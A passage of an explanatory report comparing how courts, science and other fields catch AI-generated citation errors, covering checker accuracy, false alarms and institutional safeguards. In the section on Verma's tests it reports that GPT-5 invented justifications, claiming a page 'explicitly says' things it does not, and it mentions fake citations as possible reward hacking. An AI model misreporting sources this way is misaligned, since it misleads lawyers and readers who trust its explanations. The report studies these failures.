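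The models caught 93% to 100% of citations to an unrelated case. They caught 74% to 93% when Verma substituted a case that the same opinion cited nearby. When only the page was wrong, they caught 37% to 61% of the errors in opinions and 52% to 83% in briefs. Verma gave the models the text of the cited page, so missing page numbers can't explain these failures, though they can explain those in Liu and colleagues' test.

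In one example, the altered citation for a quotation about courts having to analyse statements in context led to a page about competition between casinos in Atlantic City. GPT-5 accepted the citation and wrote that the page "explicitly says" something similar, which it does not. GPT-5 invented a justification of this kind for about two-thirds of the wrong-page errors it missed. A lawyer who reads the explanation but not the page could easily believe it, much as some of the dermatologists accepted wrong answers that seemed to have a source.

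A simple text search would have caught many of these errors. GPT-5 accepted some wrong-page citations that included quotations, and 92% of those quotations were nowhere on the cited page. Lawyers could therefore use ordinary software to check quotations against the source, and use the language model only for claims in the brief's own words. The text search would sometimes wrongly flag a quotation that a lawyer had legitimately shortened.

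When told to be stricter, the models caught more errors but also rejected more sound citations. The share of wrong pages in opinions that GPT-5 caught rose from 56% to 69%, and the share of sound citations it rejected rose from 12% to 17%.

Verma's test also has limits. Three legal analysts checked a sample and agreed with the expected answers 84% to 88% of the time, so some of the altered citations may have been acceptable. Citing the wrong page of the right case is a less serious error than citing a case that never discusses the issue. Models may be better or worse at catching the misrepresentations that chatbots actually produce.

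### Why false alarms multiply when errors are rare

False alarms can outnumber correct flags when errors are rare, as with the automatic audits of scientific references. Checkers look better in tests than in ordinary use because tests contain many more errors. For example, about a quarter of the citations in Liu and colleagues' dataset were bad.

Verma's results for briefs show how large this effect can be. GPT-5.4, with extended reasoning, caught 82% of wrong pages and wrongly flagged 14.4% of sound citations. If those rates stay the same, it would produce the following results on 1,000 citations:

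| Bad citations | Caught | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 250 | 205 | 108 | 65% |
| 50 | 41 | 137 | 23% |
| 10 | 8 | 143 | 5% |

The checker can still save time. If a lawyer needs ten minutes to check each citation, checking the 151 flagged citations in the last row would take about 25 hours, compared with 167 hours for all 1,000. But the lawyer would miss two of the ten errors. After finding that 19 flags in 20 are false, they might also start dismissing flags without checking them.

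Tools that check scientific references have the same problem. In the test by Badalova and Mayr, a tool called RefChecker found 32 of 33 faulty references but also flagged 36 of 71 sound ones, so 47% of its flags were correct. If one reference in 100 were faulty, about 2% of its flags would be correct. Institutions should therefore test a checker on ordinary documents before relying on it.

### How far the results apply to work with real penalties

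Experiments leave out the penalties that professionals face. A doctor who accepts wrong advice about an invented patient harms nobody, and a student who misses a warning loses at most a bonus. Real consequences might make people more careful. But participants know that someone is measuring their performance, and they usually review only a few items. Professionals may review hundreds under deadline pressure and rarely find anything wrong.

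The general tendency to follow wrong advice probably carries over from experiments to practice, because it has appeared among students, radiologists and other doctors using technologies decades apart. Failures in practice also fit this pattern. For example, Sullivan & Cromwell's lawyers missed AI errors even though the firm had trained them and they had reputations to lose. But the percentages from these experiments are not a reliable guide to how many errors a law firm or hospital will miss.

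*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, offers some evidence against widespread copying. The researchers compared the notes of doctors who received a chatbot's assessment with those of doctors who did not, and found no systematic difference. However, the doctors also saw the patients themselves, so they had a separate source of information, which a lawyer reading only an AI-drafted brief lacks unless they open the cited cases. The researchers did not plant errors, so the trial does not measure what share of errors doctors catch.

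Evidence about legal readers is weaker. John, Singh and Panachakel (2026), in *Can Legal AI Know When It Is Wrong?*, surveyed 380 law students in India. Students who had encountered several fabricated citations rated how often they checked AI-supplied citations at 4.2 out of 5, compared with 2.8 for those who had encountered none. Finding a fabrication may make people more careful, but students who check more will also find more fabrications. The ratings are also self-reported. About 82% of the students knew that filing invented cases could be punished as contempt of court, but the survey doesn't show whether that knowledge made them check.

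A law firm could get better evidence by planting errors in some of its drafts and counting how many its lawyers find during normal review. Before filing, someone who knew where the errors were would remove any the lawyers missed. The lawyers would be working with real clients and deadlines, and the firm could vary the number of errors to see whether people catch a smaller share when errors are rare. If the firm told its staff about the test, they might check more carefully than usual, but it could run the test permanently and benefit from the extra care.

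## Which institutional features go with errors being caught

Nobody appears to have planted the same errors in the work of several professions and compared how many each profession caught. The closest substitute is to compare the checks that different fields have for an error many of them share, the fabricated citation.

| Feature | US court filings | Scientific papers | Consultancy reports | Government reports |
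|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lookup index | Case databases, but the free ones have gaps | Crossref, PubMed and OpenAlex, all free | The same indexes for cited papers, none for claims about organisations | The same indexes for cited papers, but web links often die |
| Checker with an opposing interest | The other side, especially if it has a lawyer | Rarely anyone | Rarely anyone | Political critics, and plaintiffs if the policy harms them |
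| Someone obliged to read and decide | Judge | Editor and referees, but not for preprints | Client | Officials, and a judge only if someone can sue |
| Named signer | Lawyer or litigant | All the authors | Usually the firm | Usually the department |
| Penalty | Warnings, fines, fee orders, suspension | Rejection, a one-year arXiv ban, occasional retraction | Lost fees and reputation | Embarrassment, and sometimes a blocked policy |
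| Public correction | Database warnings on rulings that discuss bad citations | Corrections and retractions, often slow | Revised or withdrawn report | Revised report |
| Later data on misses | None | Audits of millions of references | None | None |

Medicine, software and mathematics fit this comparison less well, because their typical errors are not in citations. The software equivalent of a made-up citation is a call to a function that does not exist, which many compilers catch every time. Lean does the same for an invalid step in a formal proof. There is no index to check for a symptom that an AI scribe invents, and usually only the clinician who signs the note can notice it. But breast screening programmes, unlike any of the four fields in the table, routinely count many of the cancers they miss.

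### Whether law or science is better placed

Zhao and colleagues seem to disagree with Cao about whether errors are more likely to be caught in law or in science. Zhao and colleagues call science "arguably the best-case domain" for detecting fabrications, because it has large indexes, strong citation norms and several layers of review. They list legal filings among the fields that lack comparable infrastructure, and expect fabrications in those fields to be more common, harder to detect and less likely to be corrected. Cao thinks checking has declined more in scientific publishing than in law, where penalties give lawyers a reason to keep checking.

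The two claims are mostly about different things. An index makes checking possible, while a penalty gives someone a motive to check, and a field can have either without the other. In Cao's formula, an index lowers the cost of inspection (c_v) and a penalty raises what the signer gains from it (Δq).

The evidence supports Zhao and colleagues' point about indexes, at least for the United States. *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (2026) tested citations that language models produced. The researchers could not verify 9.37% of the legal citations (1,524 of 16,263), compared with 0.10% of the academic ones and 0.15% of the medical ones. They looked up the legal citations in CourtListener, a free archive. Westlaw or Lexis, which require subscriptions, would probably have settled many of the unverified ones. The gap therefore shows how much harder it is to check legal citations without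 a subscription.

The rest of their claim about law is less certain. No audit has measured how common fabrications are in court filings. Courts also seem quicker than journals to act on fabrications they learn about. Judge Castel fined Mata's lawyers less than four months after they filed their brief. In the Lancet audit, publishers had taken no action on more than 98% of the affected papers, although many publishers may not have known about the problem.

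Cao claims that lawyers now check AI-drafted briefs before filing them, based on court documents from 2023, including the sanctions in *Mata* and an order requiring lawyers to certify their use of AI. These documents record what judges demanded but don't show how lawyers responded. Vaquill's count includes hundreds of US cases involving lawyers, which shows that many did not check well enough. Most lawyers may still check, but nobody has measured the share who do, or whether it rose after courts began imposing fines.

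The best-documented catches were made by Avianca's lawyers and by the plaintiffs in the health department case, who had both a searchable index to check against and a motive to check. Referees have excellent indexes but little motive to use them, while someone suing without a lawyer may have a strong motive but no access to Westlaw. KPMG's readers had no index for checking its claims about Swiss railways and little reason to investigate them.

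An index, an opponent, an independent check and enough time can help people find errors. Penalties and signatures may deter people from submitting careless work, though they do not find errors themselves. Corrections limit the harm from errors that get through, and an institution can use data on missed errors to see where its checks are weak.

### Lookup indexes

Indexes have the clearest benefit, because without one a reader may be unable to tell a fabricated source from an obscure one. They also make large audits possible.

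Canada shows that a legal system can avoid the gaps found in free American case law. Liu and colleagues describe CanLII, a free database that Canada's law societies maintain. It covers all Canadian courts and is generally complete for cases decided after 2001. In the United States, the federal courts' system charges by the page, and commercial services can charge up to $100 for a search. One Ontario tribunal wrote that checking whether an AI-supplied case exists takes only "a simple search on CanLII".

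If poor access is a main cause of the American problem, Canadian litigants should file fewer fabrications per AI-assisted document than American ones, but nobody appears to have made that comparison. The tribunal's remark also suggests that some people don't use an index even when it is free.

In the California dog dispute, an invented case, *Marriage of Twigg*, got into a court order even though a single lookup would have shown that it didn't exist. This is the strongest evidence against relying on an index.

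Indexes are less useful for checking web pages, which government and consultancy reports often cite. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) cites a 2014 study which found that over 70% of the web addresses in the *Harvard Law Review*, and half of those in US Supreme Court opinions, no longer led to the original material. A reader who finds a dead link can't easily tell whether the page moved or never existed.

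### Opponents

An opponent is useful for catching an error only if finding it would help them. *Noland* and *Nuvola* show that having an opponent does not guarantee that errors are caught. In *Nuvola*, Braun did not look up the cases because he expected to win anyway.

Some judges want opposing lawyers to check citations. In *Elizondo v. City of Laredo*, which UIC Law Library describes, the court told the parties that it expected them to alert it to citation errors and urged them to be more diligent. Liu and colleagues cite several other courts that consider opposing lawyers, clerks and judges poorly placed to catch these errors. Both views may be right, since opposing lawyers have a better reason to check than most readers, but checking costs their clients money.

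Scientific papers rarely have a natural opponent, and even the people named in a false reference may have little reason to complain. Zhao and colleagues found that real researchers named in fabricated references had on average 68.8% more publications than those named in comparable real references. A well-known scientist may not notice one more citation, and an invented one adds to their apparent influence.

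A journal could pay outsiders to act as opponents and look for errors. The curl project offered payment for finding security flaws, and most of the reports it received were invalid. Complaints about fabricated references should be easier to handle, because an editor can check one in minutes. Complaints that a paper misrepresents a source would take much longer to judge.

### Independence

Adding a different kind of check can catch errors that existing checkers miss. Software caught such errors for ACL after its referees had finished, and AI did the same for the radiologists in ScreenTrustCAD.

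A check adds less when it shares a source of error with the work it checks. Asking chatbots to confirm a chatbot's work did not help Schwartz or Mostafavi. Demir notes that the AI tools in legal databases can have the same problem. Westlaw's AI answers are different from its database of cases, though a lawyer might reasonably regard Westlaw as the place to check a chatbot's work.

Google Scholar can list invented papers because other papers have cited them, so an index is not always an independent check that a paper exists. Publishers' own records are safer for this check, since a citation alone does not create a record.

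### Time to check

Many fields now produce more work for each person who might check it. Matthew Gault (2026) reported in October that arXiv was limiting submissions because the number had doubled in two years and moderators were struggling to keep up. The server still received 42,000 new papers that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). If those papers had about 30 references each, like the arXiv papers that Zhao and colleagues audited, they would contain about 1.26 million references. Checking each reference for one minute would take 21,000 hours, more than ten years of full-time work.

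Some of the growth comes from authors whose work needs the most checking. Zhao and colleagues compared authors who cited apparently fabricated works with similar authors who did not. On arXiv, the output of those who cited such works grew about 1.9 times as much as the others' from the years before 2023 to 2025.

Checkers may also become scarcer. Cao reports that employment of early-career workers fell by 16% relative to others in occupations exposed to AI, while employment of experienced workers held steady. If juniors lose the tasks that teach them a field, fewer people will later be able to judge difficult work. This long-term risk is plausible, but the employment figures do not measure anyone's ability to check work.

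Lack of time does not explain some misses, such as the placeholder names that NeurIPS reviewers overlooked. In Xu and colleagues' survey, 87% of researchers said they always verified AI-generated citations, although many also admitted to pasting references unchecked. Extra time will probably do little to improve checks that people think they have already done or consider someone else's job. A journal could test this by giving some referees more time, telling others to check the references, and counting how many planted fabrications each group finds.

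### Penalties and signatures

A court or journal can see from a signature whom to question, but the experiments on accountability give little reason to expect that signing makes professionals check more.

The evidence that penalties deter fabricated citations is weak. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) had hoped in 2023 that publicity about *Mata* would "inoculate" lawyers and other professionals against similar mistakes. Two years later he called that hope naive. Growth in AI use could also explain why the cases continued.

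Evidence about the same offender over time avoids some of this problem. In *Coomer v. Lindell*, a libel suit connected to the 2020 US election, a court considered a $5,000 penalty for repeated mis-citation. It wrote that its earlier warnings and sanctions appeared to have had "little, if any, remedial impact", according to Reason's *AI in Court*. This is only one case, and courts don't write such rulings about lawyers who changed their behaviour after a fine.

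Penalties also vary so much that lawyers can't easily predict them. UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist* describes a case in which a court ordered a lawyer to pay more than $55,000 in legal fees and recommended that the Alabama State Bar find the lawyer incompetent to practise. UIC Law Library's *Oozing Into the Courts* describes a Seventh Circuit case in which the majority only reminded a lawyer to be careful, while the dissenting judge wanted sanctions for what he called "an astonishing number" of erroneous citations.

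Some courts make checking unavoidable instead of threatening a larger fine. A Texas court ordered a litigant who had cited "fictional authority" to include a copy of every cited authority in future filings in any court, and an appeals court upheld the order, according to Reason. An invented case has no genuine copy to attach, but LoDuca filed invented opinions as if they were copies, so the court still has to read the attachments. Their contents are easier to judge than a bare reference.

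### Corrections and feedback

Corrections can stop an error from spreading, though they don't increase the share of errors caught. Scientific databases don't flag papers with fabricated references as consistently as Westlaw and Lexis attach warnings to court rulings.

Feedback on missed errors works more slowly. Screening programmes learn from interval cancers that their readers may have missed something, and conference organisers have learned from audits of papers that referees overlook references. A court usually learns about a missed fabrication only if someone happens to notice it later.

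Air traffic services log an AI system's mistakes even when they do not lead to a safety incident, according to *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for human oversight. Changes to the software often have to run in simulation for several weeks without an incident before controllers use it. A law firm could record every bad citation its lawyers remove before filing, which would show how often its AI tools fail and who catches the errors.

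Feedback does not guarantee a high catch rate, as the Danish screening results show, but it makes weaknesses visible and lets programmes test improvements.

### Why the raw counts cannot rank the fields

Clio estimates that 955 documented US cases arose from about 200 million court filings, or roughly one in 209,000. In early 2026, the Lancet audit found a fabricated reference in one of every 277 biomedical papers. This roughly 750-fold difference doesn't show how much more common fabrications are in biomedical papers, because the legal figure counts fabrications that a court caught and wrote about, while the scientific one counts fabrications that nobody stopped before publication. Many court filings are also routine notices that cite no cases.

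Differences in AI use also distort the comparison. Nobody knows what share of filings, papers or consultancy reports involve AI, and the people producing them may not always realise they are using it. Social Science Space's *A Status Check on Hallucinated Case Law Incidents* (2026) notes that the tools named in court cases include Grammarly, which many people think of as a proofreading program. Models may also make more errors in one field than in another. In *Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?*, models told that citations were expected gave an average of 1.94 per legal answer, compared with 1.23 per academic answer and 1.28 per medical answer.

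Courts and science also differ in who submits the work. Self-represented litigants account for most of the known US court cases, and many have no legal training or research subscription. Most scientific papers come from people with some training in their field. Comparing only lawyers with researchers would reduce this difference, though lawyers' errors would still be more likely to reach the public record because judges publish rulings about them.

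Courts have several features that could help catch errors, including opposing parties, judges, signature requirements and fines, so a low error rate in court would not show which of them was responsible. A better test would change one feature and keep the others the same. For example, a study could give free Westlaw access to randomly chosen self-represented litigants, then compare the errors in their filings with those in the filings of self-represented litigants who weren't chosen.

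### When fabricated citations become rarer

Better models and automatic lookups should eventually remove most fabricated citations, but other errors may fall more slowly. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations* cites a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder in which GPT-3.5 invented 55% of its citations and GPT-4 invented 18%. Among the real citations, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had substantive errors, such as a wrong volume or page. About 19 of every 100 GPT-3.5 citations were therefore real but faulty, compared with about 20 for GPT-4. So fabrications can fall sharply while the number of other faulty citations stays almost the same. These are old models, though, and the errors counted concern publication details, not what the sources say.

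A check that works mainly on fabrications would look much worse if fabrications became less common. Suppose it catches 95% of fabricated citations and 5% of misrepresented sources. If a set of briefs contains 50 of each, it catches half of all the errors. If fabrications fall to five and misrepresentations stay at 50, it catches only 13%. The briefs contain fewer errors, but the number the check misses has barely changed, from 50 to about 48.

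Readers would also lose a warning. Someone who finds an invented case has good reason to check the rest of the document, as Sullivan & Cromwell did with its own motion after Boies Schiller found errors in it. Readers get no such warning from a brief that cites only real cases, even if it misstates many of them.

*Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) argues that invented cases are only the simplest part of the problem. A dissenting opinion, a government web page and a binding statute support different kinds of claims, even if the writer reports each accurately, so a checker has to know how much authority a source has as well as what it says. Verma also argues that misrepresentation becomes more important as fabrications become easier to catch.

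Indexes should therefore become less important, and expert readers with a reason to disagree more important. Courts may then have an advantage over journals, because opposing lawyers already argue about what cases mean. Zhao and colleagues' best-case description of science applies mainly to whether references exist, and they accept that detecting misused sources remains an open problem.

### Proposals to copy checks from other fields

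Few studies compare professions directly. *The Instrumental Dissolution of Typing* (2026) compares health care, software and law, and argues that AI makes writing much faster but not verification, so checking takes up a larger share of the work. It limits this claim to fields that required checking before AI. The argument is consistent with the growth in submissions at arXiv and STOC, but it does not show which profession catches more errors.

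#### Auditing

Ken Crutchfield, a consultant who writes about legal technology, compares courts' and clients' need to trust legal documents with investors' need to trust company accounts. He thinks the work of reviewing AI output may limit the legal industry's adoption of AI more than anything else. A legal column republished by Xira suggests that law firms create internal audit teams outside their practice areas, as many corporations do, and use adversarial reviews to find errors before an opponent does.

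Such a team would avoid LoDuca's mistake of trusting a colleague of twenty-five years. But half of the firms and offices in Pfefferkorn's sample of US cases were solo practitioners, who have nobody to put on an audit team. Outside inspection, like the PCAOB's reviews of company audits, could cover them too. A bar association could check the citations in a random sample of filings without waiting for a complaint. Inspection would give courts the failure rates they lack, though it would not remove all the errors.

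#### Penalties in science

arXiv has borrowed the idea of professional suspension. The Next Web calls its one-year ban the first formal penalty by a major preprint platform for unchecked AI output. The requirement of "incontrovertible evidence" protects authors from mistaken accusations. It also means that the ban will rarely apply to misrepresented sources, because authors can dispute what a source means and human writers make the same mistakes.

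Scientific journals and conferences could also copy the Texas order by requiring authors to supply a working identifier and the supporting passage for each important reference. This would move some of the work from referees to authors. A model could invent the passage too, but ordinary software could compare it with the source wherever the full text is available.

#### Confidential reporting

Several proposals would copy aviation's approach to mistakes. *Safe for Whom?*, a pilot's article on CircleID, compares the US Aviation Safety Reporting System with a proposed exchange for findings about AI security incidents. Aviation reports go to NASA, which cannot enforce aviation rules. NASA protects the reporter's identity, and a prompt report gives limited immunity for an inadvertent violation.

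*Bubble, Bubble, AI's Rumble* (2025) proposes a global database of AI incidents in finance, partly on this model. *Beyond Training* (2026) discusses a similar argument that incident reporting under the EU AI Act could improve if reports were separated from liability and independent bodies handled investigations. The AI Incident Database already collects public reports of failures, and McGregor (2026), in *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem*, says that aviation and nuclear power inspired it.

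Fear of punishment seems to discourage reporting. In *Practicing Just Culture in Biomedical Laboratories*, Vijayan interviewed 15 laboratory workers and five aviation workers. The laboratory workers were extremely reluctant to report safety incidents because they feared blame and stigma. The sample is small, and commercial aviation also differs from laboratories in that the law requires protection for people who report honest mistakes.

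The same fear may have affected lawyers such as Schwartz, who told nobody when Avianca could not find his cases. Courts could promise a lower fine to lawyers who promptly report their own fabricated citations, while still making them pay the other side's costs. Rule 11 already offers something similar when an opponent asks for sanctions, by giving lawyers 21 days to withdraw the filing. But immunity would not have helped LoDuca notice the error, because he had not opened the cases. It could also weaken deterrence if lawyers expected to escape a fine by confessing after someone else had started looking.

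Voluntary reports also cannot provide a catch rate, since people report only the mistakes they know about and choose to disclose. In an airline's Line Operations Safety Audit, trained observers sit in the cockpit on ordinary flights and record errors, including those the crew corrects. Courts could similarly have clerks check every citation in a random sample of briefs and compare the results with what opponents and judges had noticed. At 20 citations per brief and two minutes per lookup, checking 1,000 briefs for fabricated citations would take about 670 hours. Checking for misrepresented sources would take far longer, so clerks could read a smaller sample of the cited cases in full.
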